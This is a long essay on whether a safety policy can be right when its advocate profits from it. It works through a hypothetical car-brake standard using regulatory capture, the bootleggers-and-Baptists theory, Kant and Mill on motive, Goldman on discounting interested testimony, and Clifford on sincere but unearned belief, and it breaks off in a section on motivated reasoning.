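# Can a safety policy be right when its advocate profits from it? Motive, self-interest and sincerity

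## Policy merit, motive and credibility are separate questions

People and companies often campaign for safety rules that would also make them money. Chemical, tobacco and oil companies have done it, and since 2023 several AI companies have asked governments to regulate AI. An *interested advocate* is a person or organisation that argues for a policy from which it would gain. That gain could count against the policy, the advocate's character, the advocate's honesty, or the facts and figures the advocate supplies, but critics usually point to it as if it settled the matter. Economists have worried about the problem since Adam Smith in 1776, and logicians have written about when a speaker's interest is a fair objection to what the speaker says.

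Suppose a company that makes unusually good car brakes campaigns for a law requiring every new car to be able to stop from 100 km/h within 36 metres. Its own brakes already manage this and most of its competitors' brakes do not, so the law would bring it customers. In a report supporting the campaign, it estimates that weak brakes kill 400 people each year. This raises four separate questions: whether the standard is a good policy, whether the company deserves credit for backing it, whether the company means what it says, and whether anyone should believe its account of the danger.

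The *merit* of a policy is how good or right it is, judged by its effects and by the rights and duties it respects. For the brake standard, that means the crashes it would prevent, the price of better brakes, and how drivers would respond. Drivers' responses can defeat a well-meant rule. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), recalled that the catalytic converters fitted to US cars to cut emissions needed unleaded petrol, which cost more. Thrifty drivers used leaded petrol instead, which wrecked the converters, and their cars polluted more than cars with slightly modified engines would have. The motives of the rule's advocates play no part in this explanation. The brake maker's profit matters to the policy's merit only as one effect among others, for instance if competitors go out of business and prices rise.

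Credit depends on *motive*, which is what moves someone to act. The brake maker may want money, fewer deaths, or both. A company's motives are those of the people who decide what it does, and they may disagree. Motive differs from *intention*, which is what someone aims to bring about. A maker whose only motive is money can still intend that every car on the road should stop in 36 metres, because that is how it will make money. Philosophers call the credit someone earns for doing a right act for the right reason *moral worth*. On many views, a maker motivated only by money earns little of it, even if the law it supports saves hundreds of lives.

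*Sincerity* means believing what one says and wanting the policy one says one wants. It differs from purity of motive, though the two are easily confused. The money-minded maker may be sincere, because it believes its report and does want the law, even if it wants it for the money. A maker could also be only partly sincere, if it believed every word about the danger but hoped the bill would stay stuck in committee, where it keeps brakes in the news at no cost.

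The maker has a *conflict of interest* over the report's figure of 400 deaths, meaning that a private gain could distort a judgement that others rely on. The conflict exists even if the company's engineers count honestly, because wanting a conclusion can steer their reasoning towards it without their noticing (*motivated reasoning*).

The three questions can have any combination of answers. A founder who lost a daughter in a crash might campaign at a loss, with badly wrong figures, for a standard that saves nobody. The founder is sincere and deserves credit, but the policy is still poor. A cynic with correct figures may be promoting an excellent policy. The questions do overlap when outsiders cannot check the figure of 400, because their judgement of the policy then depends partly on whether they trust the maker.

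### Three ways to gain

An advocate can profit from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, which economists call *raising rivals' costs*. The brake law does this openly, but often the effect comes from paperwork and is harder to see. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The US Food and Drug Administration requires proof that new drugs are safe and effective, and large established firms can bear the cost of that proof far better than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman presents these effects as drawbacks to weigh against the benefits of rules that may, on balance, still improve health or safety.

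A company can also profit from the warning itself. A report on deaths caused by weak brakes advertises strong ones, and it may attract engineers who want their work to save lives. The company gains these benefits when it speaks, whether or not any law follows. A maker that profits only in this way has no reason to care how the standard is worded or to spend anything on getting it passed. The company's actions when a bill is close to a vote are therefore more informative than its earlier speeches.

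A company can also gain from looking responsible. The brake maker may fear a much harsher law, say one that made it liable for every crash in which brakes played a part. By proposing a moderate standard early, it earns the trust of legislators and perhaps a role in writing the rules. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, thinks some AI firms seek influence over regulation because they expect costlier rules if they stay out. When a proposal heads off a harsher law, its merit depends on how it compares with that law as well as with no standard, since a weak standard may be better than none and still much worse than the law it prevented.

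### Regulatory capture, and the bootleggers and Baptists

*Regulatory capture* is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article that made it famous. In that article, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He saw rules that really hurt an industry, such as special taxes on whiskey or playing cards, as exceptions.

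Stigler asked why a powerful industry would want regulation when it could ask for cash. He answered that cash attracts newcomers, who would take a share of it, while control over who may enter the market keeps them out. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He drew on cases like this to hypothesize that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

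The article's best evidence concerns trucks. In the early 1930s every US state limited their size and weight, and the railroads, which were losing freight to them, helped bring this about. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Road safety doesn't explain that difference. Stigler then compared limits across the states. They were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks competed poorly over long distances), and where more of the highways had a high-quality surface. The last result matters because heavy trucks damage bad roads, which gave the public its own reason to want limits. Stigler cautioned that the causation might run the other way, since states that needed trucks had reason to build good roads. Still,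 the pattern is consistent with a rule that both served the railroads and protected the roads.

Stigler's thesis is too strong as a universal claim. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses, and Peltzman offers a less absolute version of the thesis while insisting that Stigler's broader insight still matters. Stigler's work gives a reason to check whether the brake standard would shut out competitors, but it cannot replace that check.

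Stigler's theory largely left out people who want a rule for moral reasons, and Yandle added them. In 1976 Yandle had joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew quite a bit. More surprisingly, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared that the economists might succeed in getting rid of them.

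The explanation used an example from the American South, where Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because the closures remove their competition for a day. The Baptists justify the law publicly while the bootleggers quietly profit. Regulators are content too, since a blanket closure is easy to administer. In the brake case, the families of crash victims and the road-safety charities would be the Baptists, and the maker would be the bootlegger.

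Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". It helps to explain why some rules pass and last, but it does not show whether Sunday drinking does harm, and the Baptists may be right that it does. The theory also does not divide people cleanly into bootleggers and Baptists. R Street grants that many campaigners for AI safety are undoubtedly sincere, and that people inside an industry may share their concerns. Yandle, writing in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, described OpenAI head Sam Altman's call for AI licensing as possibly altruistic ("who can know?") and also as the move of a potential bootlegger.

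The theory is most useful for examining the form a rule takes. One of Yandle's examples is a requirement that petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much at far lower cost. Regulators like uniform rules because they are simple to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. Firms like rules that protect them from competition and new technology. A brake law that sets a stopping distance lets each company choose how to meet it. If the draft instead requires a particular disc design, and the campaigning company holds the patent, the company's financial interest has probably shaped the text. A reader can see this from the draft without knowing what the company's managers feel.

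### Adam Smith's advice

Smith gave legislators a practical rule two centuries earlier, at the end of Book I of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). When merchants or manufacturers propose a new commercial law, legislators should examine it for a long time before adopting it, "not only with the most scrupulous, but with the most suspicious attention". Smith thought the interest of these groups was never exactly the same as the public's. He also thought they understood their own interest better than other people understood theirs, and had often used this advantage to persuade others to give up both their own interest and the public's.

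Smith's language is strong, but he is telling legislators to scrutinize merchants' proposals, not to vote against them all. A long, suspicious examination would be pointless if its result were known beforehand. AdamSmithWorks' *Are the Interests of Those Who Live by Profit Ours?* (2020) likewise warns against concluding from Smith that business interests and the general interest can never coincide. Automatic rejection would also be easy to exploit. If a legislature blocked every standard the brake maker endorsed, the maker could defeat any standard it disliked by endorsing it.

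### When "you only say that because you profit" is fair

Logic textbooks use the term *circumstantial ad hominem* for answering someone's case by alleging a selfish motive. Hitchcock reports in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* (2006) that they usually class it as a fallacy, on the grounds that the motive is irrelevant to the merits of the position. Hitchcock doubts that there is a distinct fallacy here. Courts rightly take a witness's interests into account.

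Samuel Johnson distinguished argument from testimony in a conversation on 30 May 1784, which Boswell recorded in *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*. Sir James Johnston had said that he disregarded lawyers' arguments before the House of Commons because the lawyers were paid to speak. Johnson replied that "argument is argument", and that one has to attend to it if it is good, though one could disregard paid testimony. Borrowing an image from Francis Bacon, he compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which flies as hard when a child shoots it.

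The brake maker's campaign contains both claims that readers can check and claims they must take on trust. A car that brakes less sharply needs more road to stop, and this is true even when a company says it to sell brakes. If the figure of 400 deaths comes from public crash records and the report explains its method, others can repeat the count. Dismissing either claim because the company sells brakes is a fallacy. But if the report also relies on tests in the company's own laboratory that nobody else has seen, readers have only the company's word for the results, and its interest is a fair reason to trust that word less.

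Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a philosophical study of how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree, offers a way to think about how much less an interested party's word should count. The weight of someone's assertion depends on how likely they would be to make it if it were true, divided by how likely they would be to make it if it were false. Goldman uses this ratio to show that an expert who would echo a colleague whether or not the colleague was right adds nothing to the colleague's opinion. The ratio also applies to interested parties. If a reader gives the laboratory's result an even chance of being right, and a neutral agency would announce such a result 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, the ratio is 8. The agency's announcement should then raise the reader's confidence from 50% to about 89%. A brake maker might announce the same result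 95% of the time if it were true and 76% of the time if it were false. That ratio is 1.25, so the brake maker's announcement should raise the reader's confidence only to about 56%.

If the maker would have announced the result whatever the tests showed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader who started at 50% stays there. A speaker's interest can make a statement uninformative, but it does not turn the statement into evidence for the opposite. People who reason "they profit from saying it, so it must be false" are mistaken, even when their suspicion is justified.

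Goldman also cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how large the effect of interest can be. In that study, 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Knowing who paid for the research therefore helped to predict its conclusion, which is reason enough to give company-sponsored conclusions less weight. The gap does not prove that anybody lied, because companies may have chosen to fund studies of drugs they expected to do well. We also can't tell from the figures alone which group was nearer the truth.

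The discount should remain open to revision. Woods argues in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that doubting an opponent's good faith is no fallacy as long as the doubt is presumptive and provisional. The brake maker can answer the doubt by releasing the laboratory's data or letting a rival repeat the tests, so that others can check its claims. Woods's condition can be hard to meet, because, as Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, unconscious bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

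The brake maker's competitors also have money at stake. If they say the standard would add a ruinous sum to the price of a car, and base that figure on their own unpublished accounts, their claim deserves the same skepticism. Goldman observes that experts on both sides of a dispute often have compromising interests, and that these help a layperson choose between them only when one side's are clearly greater. When they are about equal, Goldman considers track records the best remaining guide, which here means checking whether the brake maker's earlier warnings came true and whether the last safety rule cost what the competitors said it would.

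## Kant's shopkeeper and Mill's rescuer: does motive affect rightness?

Philosophers have used two short examples to frame the argument about people who do the right thing because it pays. One is about a shopkeeper's prices, and the other is about a man who saves someone from drowning.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, including children. Duty requires this, but it is also good business. In the simplified English of *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*, the shopkeeper may keep his prices equal in a buyers' market to avoid losing customers. The customers get honest service whatever his motive, so we can't infer his motive from how he treats them. If he is honest only for the sake of trade, his act conforms to duty but has no moral worth.

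The philosopher Velleman compares the first shopkeeper with a second, who would like to shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. Both give the correct change, but Kant credits only the second with moral worth. Velleman calls this one of the most puzzling claims in the book. Kant even thinks that a person who helps others because it makes him glad earns no moral worth by it, though he deserves encouragement.

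In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill says that a rescuer who saves someone from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. Utilitarians hold that an act is right if it produces the most happiness, and Mill says they have gone further than almost anyone in insisting that "the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action", though he thinks it has much to do with the worth of the agent. He estimates that ninety-nine hundredths of our actions are done from motives other than duty, and considers this quite proper as long as duty does not condemn the act.

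So Kant and Mill agree that acting for money doesn't make these acts wrong. The shopkeeper still charges fair prices, and the rescuer still saves the swimmer. By the same reasoning, if the 36-metre brake standard is a good one, the brake maker does nothing wrong by supporting it for money.

Kant and Mill differ on what to evaluate next. Kant evaluates the principle the shopkeeper acted on. If that principle was to do whatever is most profitable, he would overcharge children as soon as that paid better. Mill evaluates the habits of character that an act reveals, because they are likely to lead to useful or hurtful acts. Natural kindness therefore counts in a person's favor for Mill but not for Kant.

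Mill's measure seems to imply, awkwardly, that self-interest deserves moral praise, since it is a very useful habit. The jurist John Austin pointed out in 1832 that a man who digs or spins to earn money adds to the general stock of goods, though the general good is not his motive. Sverdlik, in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, finds an answer in the later utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and in G. E. Moore, who separated the usefulness of a motive from the usefulness of praising it. Self-interest is common without encouragement, so there is little point in praising it. On this view, a legislator can welcome the brake maker's support and save the praise for people who campaign at a loss.

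### The tyrant's rescue, and a law meant to exclude rivals

The Reverend J. Llewellyn Davies thought Mill had gone too far. In his example, a tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him. Davies asked whether anyone could call that rescue morally right.

Mill replied in a footnote to a later edition that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant's rescue differs from an ordinary one in more than its motive, because it is "the necessary first step of an act far more atrocious" than letting the man drown. Mill says that the morality of the act depends entirely on the intention, meaning what the agent wills to do, and that the motive affects it only when it changes what he does.

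The reply is weak where an act's results differ from its intention. If the tyrant drops dead on the beach and his enemy walks free, the rescue has excellent results, even though it was meant as the start of an atrocity. A utilitarian who wants to judge acts by their results cannot easily say that everything depends on intention. Sverdlik also finds the footnote less persuasive than the passage it was meant to defend. But the footnote does suggest a good question about anyone who does good for gain, namely what else they plan to do.

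The brake maker might simply plan to make money by selling good brakes to companies that now need them. The profit is then like the rescuer's fee, and the campaign is as right as it would be if bereaved parents had run it. At worst, the maker could plan to use the law to bankrupt its competitors, then have the standard relaxed and sell poor brakes at high prices. This would be like the tyrant's rescue, because the public would get safer cars for a few years as the first step towards something worse than it had before.

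A more likely plan lies between these. The maker wants the standard to last because its competitors cannot meet it, so excluding them is part of its aim. That need not make the campaign wrong, because any standard worth having excludes cars that cannot stop in time. The objectionable intention is to exclude competitors whether or not their brakes are safe. This intention would show if a competitor found a cheap way to stop within 36 metres. A maker that intended safer cars, even purely for profit, could leave its proposal unchanged, but one that intended exclusion would have to ask for 30 metres or for its patented disc design.

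The legislators who vote for the standard act separately from the maker and have their own intentions. A bad plan by the maker counts against the law only to the extent that the law would help the plan succeed. Legislators who see the plan can often block it and still keep the standard, for instance by requiring the maker to license its patent at a fixed fee.

### The modern dispute

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon extended Mill's separation of act from agent to intentions. One of Thomson's examples is a doctor whose dying patient is in terrible pain and wants a drug that will relieve it but also kill him. The doctor dislikes the patient and looks forward to being rid of him. Her attitude is a serious moral fault, but if giving the drug is permissible at all, it is permissible for her. Thomson finds it absurd to make the patient wait until a doctor with better intentions comes on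 duty.

Scanlon, in the opening paper of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), explains why we are tempted to think that a bad motive makes an act wrong. He uses "intention" to include a person's reasons for acting, so his argument applies to motives too. Suppose someone breaks a promise because breaking it is profitable. Afterwards we may say that he was wrong to put his own advantage first. But if he had asked beforehand why he should keep the promise, we would have told him that he had promised, not that he would be aiming at his own benefit. The act was wrong because of the promise, and his greed was a fault in the way he decided. Since both criticisms are true, people mistake his greed for the reason the act was wrong.

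Similarly, the reasons for and against the brake standard are its effects on crashes, costs and competition. Knowing whether its sponsor is greedy does not help a legislator decide how to vote.

Scanlon accepted that intention can matter. In his example, someone describes his campaign strategy to a close friend who secretly means to run for the same office. It is wrong of her to let him go on talking, because she is taking advantage of his false belief about her. Scanlon develops the idea in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). According to Lillehammer's *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010), he allows in the book that intentions help to predict what an agent will do next, and that it can be wrong to mislead people about one's reasons, as when someone feigns concern for a rich relative's health in order to inherit. Intentions also give an act its *meaning*, the significance that the agent's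 reasons have for other people. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates this with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but not for the reasons that make it required, so his subjects would be foolish to feel safe.

Steven Sverdlik argues that motives sometimes make an act right or wrong. He thinks even a consequentialist, who judges acts by how good their results are, can agree. Although a motive comes before the act, he argues that it also guides how the person carries out the act, and that other people notice and care, so it can affect the results.

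His example is a pair of teenage granddaughters. One loves playing cards with her grandmother, so a visit gives each of them 10 units of happiness, 20 in all. If she stays away, she enjoys herself elsewhere (10) and her grandmother is sad (−5), for a total of 5. The other granddaughter dislikes the visits and comes only from a sense of duty, the motive Kant favoured. Her reluctance shows, and a visit leaves each of them at −5, a total of −10, while staying away again gives 5. On these numbers the first girl is right to visit and the second is wrong to, because their motives change how much happiness a visit produces.

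Scanlon could accept nearly all of this and say that the grandmother's unhappiness, not the motive behind it, counts against the second visit. The two are therefore closer than they look. Sverdlik also agrees with Mill about the drowning man and thinks motive rarely changes rightness. But Sverdlik's point does apply to the brake maker, because a company that cares only about sales may campaign differently from one that cares about preventing crashes. It might fight hard for the clause that excludes a competitor and give up the clause on inspections. Its motive would then affect the quality of the law by changing its text.

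In *Motive and Rightness*, a review of Sverdlik's 2011 book of the same name, Pendergraft agrees that motives matter but sees a gap in this explanation. Refusing to shake someone's hand can be wrong if the reason is racism. But if the racist hides his reason perfectly, the refusal will look the same and have the same effects as an innocent one, and Sverdlik's account then gives no basis for calling it wrong. Sverdlik acknowledges this drawback. Pendergraft also notes that the desire for money, unlike malice, seems a neutral motive, so it is hard to see how adding it to a permissible act could make the act wrong.

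Lillehammer challenges Scanlon with a case in which intention seems to matter. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent contest threw you out in disgust. This is true, and they would have heard it eventually, but I say it now purely to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks my intention helps make this the kind of act it is, and that once we know it was a deliberate humiliation, we need no deeper explanation of why it was wrong. This seems right about humiliation. The argument is less of a problem for someone who supports a safety standard for profit, because we can fully describe what that person is doing, and to whom, without mentioning the profit.

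### A law passed from hostility

Laws are a harder test for both sides. In 1901 an all-white convention rewrote Alabama's constitution, and its president said its aim was to establish white supremacy as far as federal law allowed. Section 182 of the new constitution took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes. It did not mention race, but the delegates chose crimes that they believed black people committed more often. People convicted of passing a worthless cheque lost the vote, while those convicted of assaulting a police officer or of second-degree manslaughter could keep it. An expert for the officials defending the section estimated that by January 1903 it had disenfranchised about ten times as many black people as white. The U.S. Supreme Court described these facts in *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), which held the section unconstitutional.

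By Scanlon's method, we can judge the section wrong without knowing the delegates' motives. It took votes from people who had a claim to them, and no respectable purpose would single out bad cheques and leave out manslaughter. The list of crimes shows the lack of such a purpose, much as the Texas truck limits did. Sverdlik can add the harm that people suffer when they know their state has written a law against them. Even Mill could object to more than the delegates' feelings, since they willed to deprive black citizens of the vote, and that was a bad intention.

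The closure of the public swimming pools in Jackson, Mississippi, is a harder case. After a federal court ordered the city to integrate its recreational facilities, the city closed four of its five public pools and gave up its lease on the fifth. In 1971 the Supreme Court let the closures stand by five votes to four in *Palmer v. Thompson* (Eisenberg 1986). Cities close pools for many ordinary reasons, and these closures kept everyone out. If they were wrong because they insulted black residents, the insult came from the city's reason for closing the pools, so motive is relevant again. Scanlon can reply that publicly treating people as inferior is wrong in itself. But if the council had hidden its reason behind a budget report and nobody had ever suspected it, Scanlon could not point to a public insult and Sverdlik could not count any extra harm. Anyone who still thinks the closures would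 be wrong believes that motive can matter in its own right.

Brinkmann (2017), in *Political Anti-Intentionalism*, argues that lawmakers' motives don't affect the legitimacy of most laws. A law is legitimate, roughly, if the government had the right to make it, and Brinkmann separates this from whether the law is just or good. He imagines an elected party of religious fanatics who reform a welfare system to bring about the Kingdom of God. They follow every procedure, listen to everyone, and produce a fairer system than the old one. Brinkmann thinks the reform is fully legitimate. People who disagree deeply still need to settle which laws bind them, and they can do that more easily by looking at what a law does than by guessing at the thoughts of hundreds of legislators. Any official can claim to have meant well, and that claim is hard to disprove.

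The argument works in the other direction too. If a government raises the minimum wage to help the poor and the increase leaves them worse off, its good intentions may excuse the ministers but don't justify the policy. Likewise, a campaigner's proposal on AI safety or road safety should be judged the same way whether or not the campaigner has money at stake. Brinkmann allows an exception where a hostile purpose is universally clear and clearly condemnable, as when a government deliberately keeps a minority powerless. Section 182 fits this exception well.

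American courts have a rule for laws passed with several motives. In the Alabama case, the U.S. Supreme Court first asked whether racial discrimination had been a substantial factor. If so, the law's defenders had to show that it would have passed anyway. The officials argued that the convention had also wanted to stop poor whites from voting, but the section was still invalid because it would not have passed without the racial aim. Take Care's *The Muslim Ban* explains that a rule adopted for unconstitutional motives can be invalid even where the same rule, adopted for legitimate ones, would stand.

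Courts have been much slower to strike down laws on the ground that somebody profited. The Heritage Foundation's *Bad Intentions* discusses *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), a dispute over a sale of public land in Georgia that speculators had secured by bribing legislators. Chief Justice John Marshall declined to judge the original law by the motives of those who passed it. There is a good reason to treat a profit motive differently from racial hostility. Racial hostility includes a wish to deprive its targets of something, while whether a wish for money hurts anyone depends on how the person pursues it.

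### Mixed motives

Even if profit doesn't affect whether the campaign is right, it may reduce the credit the brake maker deserves. The directors probably want both the money and the safer roads. Even when a person has a single motive, philosophers disagree about what it must be for the act to have moral worth. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two camps. One gives credit only to people who act because the act is right, and the other to people who act because of the features that make it right. On the second view, a director who simply wants fewer people to die deserves credit without ever thinking about duty. Tal and Tierney argue that more than one kind of motivation can give an act moral worth.

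Barbara Herman, in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), defends a version of Kant's view that allows mixed motives. An agent may also want what duty requires, as long as duty determines the action. Herman thinks the trouble with the shopkeeper is that his honesty depends on luck. His interest in trade may lead him to charge fair prices for forty years, but only because his circumstances happen to reward them. Nomy Arpaly takes the opposing view in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Her example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps the enslaved Jim escape while believing that doing so is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim as a person, which is what makes the help right. She also holds that an agent deserves more credit the deeper their concern.

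This suggests a familiar test, which is to ask whether someone would still do the same thing if it were not profitable. The first shopkeeper fails this test, and Velleman's second shopkeeper passes. The test is sensible to apply to a company, but the answer can mislead.

Suppose the brake campaign costs £10 million. The directors expect £6 million of extra profit, and they would spend up to £5 million just to save the lives. Together that makes £11 million, so they go ahead. Neither reason would have been enough alone, so calling them either cynics or altruists ignores part of why they acted. Herman would probably deny that their act has moral worth, because their concern for the lives was too weak to decide the matter. Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), gives people credit to the degree that their reasons match the reasons that make the act right, so the directors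 would get some.

Markovits also offers a counterexample to this kind of test. A fanatical dog-lover risks his life to rescue strangers for their own sake, though he would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him at the time. It seems mean to deny him credit because of what he would have done in other circumstances.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company that would be willing to act at a loss might still be acting purely for profit. It would pass the test because of a concern that played no part in what it did. A small company that drops its campaign when the money runs out may care a great deal about road deaths but be unable to pay its staff. The size of the loss and what the company could afford therefore both matter.

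Nobody can observe what a maker would have done if its safety standard had been unprofitable, so the best available evidence is how it behaves when the profit actually changes, for example when competitors catch up and the standard no longer brings in customers. Even then, some doubt about its motive remains. In the translation that Saylor Academy reproduces, Kant concedes that it is "always doubtful" whether people who do what duty requires do it strictly from duty. They may not know themselves, since people can act from self-interest without recognising it.

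### Must public argument be sincere?

A company can be open about its motives even when they are not admirable, but Milton Friedman complained in 1970 that many companies were not. His *New York Times Magazine* essay, "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", describes a large employer in a small town that pays for local amenities. This may help it to attract good staff, lower its wage bill and reduce theft. Friedman thought the company's own interest justified the spending, but he objected to companies calling it social responsibility, which he described as "hypocritical window-dressing". He recognised that he could not consistently ask executives to stop, because that would be asking them to exercise a social responsibility. Still, he admired owners who refused to talk this way because they thought it was "approaching fraud".

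The complaint is easy to misapply, because a brake maker that wants the law only for the sales can still be sincere about the policy. If it says "we support this law because it will save lives", though, it misrepresents its motive. That is a fault, and on Scanlon's view it can wrong the people it misleads, who may let the maker help draft the rules because they think it disinterested. But exposing the fault does not change the case for the law.

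John Rawls held that citizens and officials should justify political decisions with reasons that others could reasonably accept, and should sincerely believe those reasons sufficient. Micah Schwartzman has defended the sincerity requirement at length, including in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011). Part of his argument is that people offer reasons in public deliberation so that others can test and perhaps correct them. Someone who offers reasons he does not believe prevents others from testing his real ones, and his listeners waste their effort refuting arguments that never persuaded him.

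Sincerity in this sense does not require full disclosure. In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Schwartzman argues that judges must believe the justifications they give but have no general duty of candour. By that standard, the brake maker may leave its profits out of a speech as long as it believes the safety case is sufficient by itself. But unlike a judge, who is not supposed to have a financial stake in the verdict, the brake maker profits from the policy it advocates. Listeners who do not know this cannot discount its unverifiable claims as they should, so it owes them a disclosure of its interest, even if it need not confess its motives.

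Jon Elster thinks public argument can do some good even when the speakers are hypocrites, an effect he called the civilizing force of hypocrisy. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, contrasts politics as a market, where people bargain over private interests, with politics as a forum. In a forum nobody can just say "choose this because it is good for me", so a selfish speaker has to appeal to the common good. Elster (1995), in *Strategic Uses of Argument*, studies how this works among people who are arguing and bargaining at once, such as the delegates who wrote the US Constitution. Speakers who want to persuade must avoid principles that fit their own interest too perfectly, because listeners will notice the self-interest. They must also stick to a principle once they have used it, even after it stops serving them. Both constraints move their proposals somewhat towards other people's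 interests.

This pressure is limited because there are many principles to choose from, and a well-advised company can usually find one close to what it wants. The pressure also depends on listeners remembering what the company said last year, and it disappears in a private meeting with a minister. A company that argues for strict rules in public and against them in private avoids the pressure Elster describes and also fails Schwartzman's standard.

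Schwartzman's claim about what speakers owe their listeners is compatible with Elster's account of what happens when speakers fall short. Elster's account is more useful to listeners who want to protect themselves, because they can check a speaker's consistency but can rarely check what a speaker believes. The political theorist Elizabeth Markovits, in *The Politics of Sincerity*, warns that the search for sincere politicians distracts voters from whether the politicians' claims are true. Chrisman, in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, argues that sincerity is valuable but that debate also needs what he calls discursive integrity, roughly a readiness to stand behind one's claims and answer for them.

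The brake maker can have that integrity whatever its motives. If it tells the legislature that no family should have to share the road with a car that needs 45 metres to stop, and later asks for an exemption for its own delivery vans, anyone can quote that testimony against it.

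## Clifford's shipowner: how interest shapes sincere belief

Someone can take public responsibility for a claim and sincerely believe it, yet have come to believe it because it was profitable. W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship was poorly built and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive and the doubts make him unhappy, so he sets about overcoming them. He tells himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors of dishonesty. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

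Clifford considers the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. His sincerity does not excuse him, because the evidence he had gave him no right to think the ship safe. He could have earned that right by investigating patiently, but he silenced his doubts instead. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship completes this voyage and many more. He thinks the owner is just as guilty and only escaped discovery. This is easier to accept as a judgement of the owner's conduct than of everything he owes. He took the same risk with the same excuse in both versions, but he has families to compensate only if the ship sinks.

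Clifford's second example is closer to a public campaign. Some people on an island form a society to expose a religious group, which they accuse of stealing children to teach them its doctrines. They believe the charge and do all they can to ruin the careers of the people they name. A commission then finds that the accused are innocent and that the campaigners could easily have learned this if they had tried. Clifford adds that even if a later and better inquiry had proved the accused guilty, the campaigners would still have had no right to their belief.

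A person can therefore be sincere without having inquired honestly. Suppose a director of the brake maker believes the figure of 400 deaths because he wants it to be true, and has never asked how the engineers arrived at it. He is sincere when he repeats it to legislators. If the figure later proves correct, that supports the brake standard, but it doesn't make the way he formed his belief any more honest. A director who checked the figure carefully and got it wrong would have behaved better.

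In January 1877 The Spectator said Clifford was hardly justified in using the shipowner to illustrate the wickedness of credulity. The objection has some force, since risking other people's lives to save on repairs is worse than believing too easily. Clifford had already considered a similar objection, that the owner was wrong to send the ship out unexamined but not wrong in what he believed about her. He agreed that even an owner who felt certain should have the ship examined. But he added that someone who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. Psychologists have since tested that claim.

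Clifford concluded that it is wrong for anyone, anywhere, ever to believe anything on insufficient evidence. This helped provoke William James's "The Will to Believe" twenty years later, as Bivona recounts in *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*. James was defending beliefs, such as religious faith, on questions that evidence cannot settle, whereas a shipwright could have settled whether the hull was sound. People who campaign for safety rules need only accept a narrower duty than Clifford's, the duty to inquire properly before asking others to bear costs or risks based on what they believe.

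### How a wish gets into the reasoning

The shipowner's methods are ordinary. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that people come to believe what they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Their wish influences which memories, facts and rules of inference they use to build it. The result feels objective to them because they do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that a different wish might have led them to the opposite conclusion. The shipowner remembered the safe voyages and paid less attention to the repairs. A rival hoping to take his passengers could have used the same ship's history to argue that she was past her best.

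People also hold unwelcome conclusions to a higher standard of proof. In one of Kunda's studies, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, and it mattered among women only when the article described the health risk as serious. In a later study by Sherman and Kunda, participants read either that caffeine sped up a disease or that it slowed it down. Those whose habits made the conclusion unwelcome listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound.

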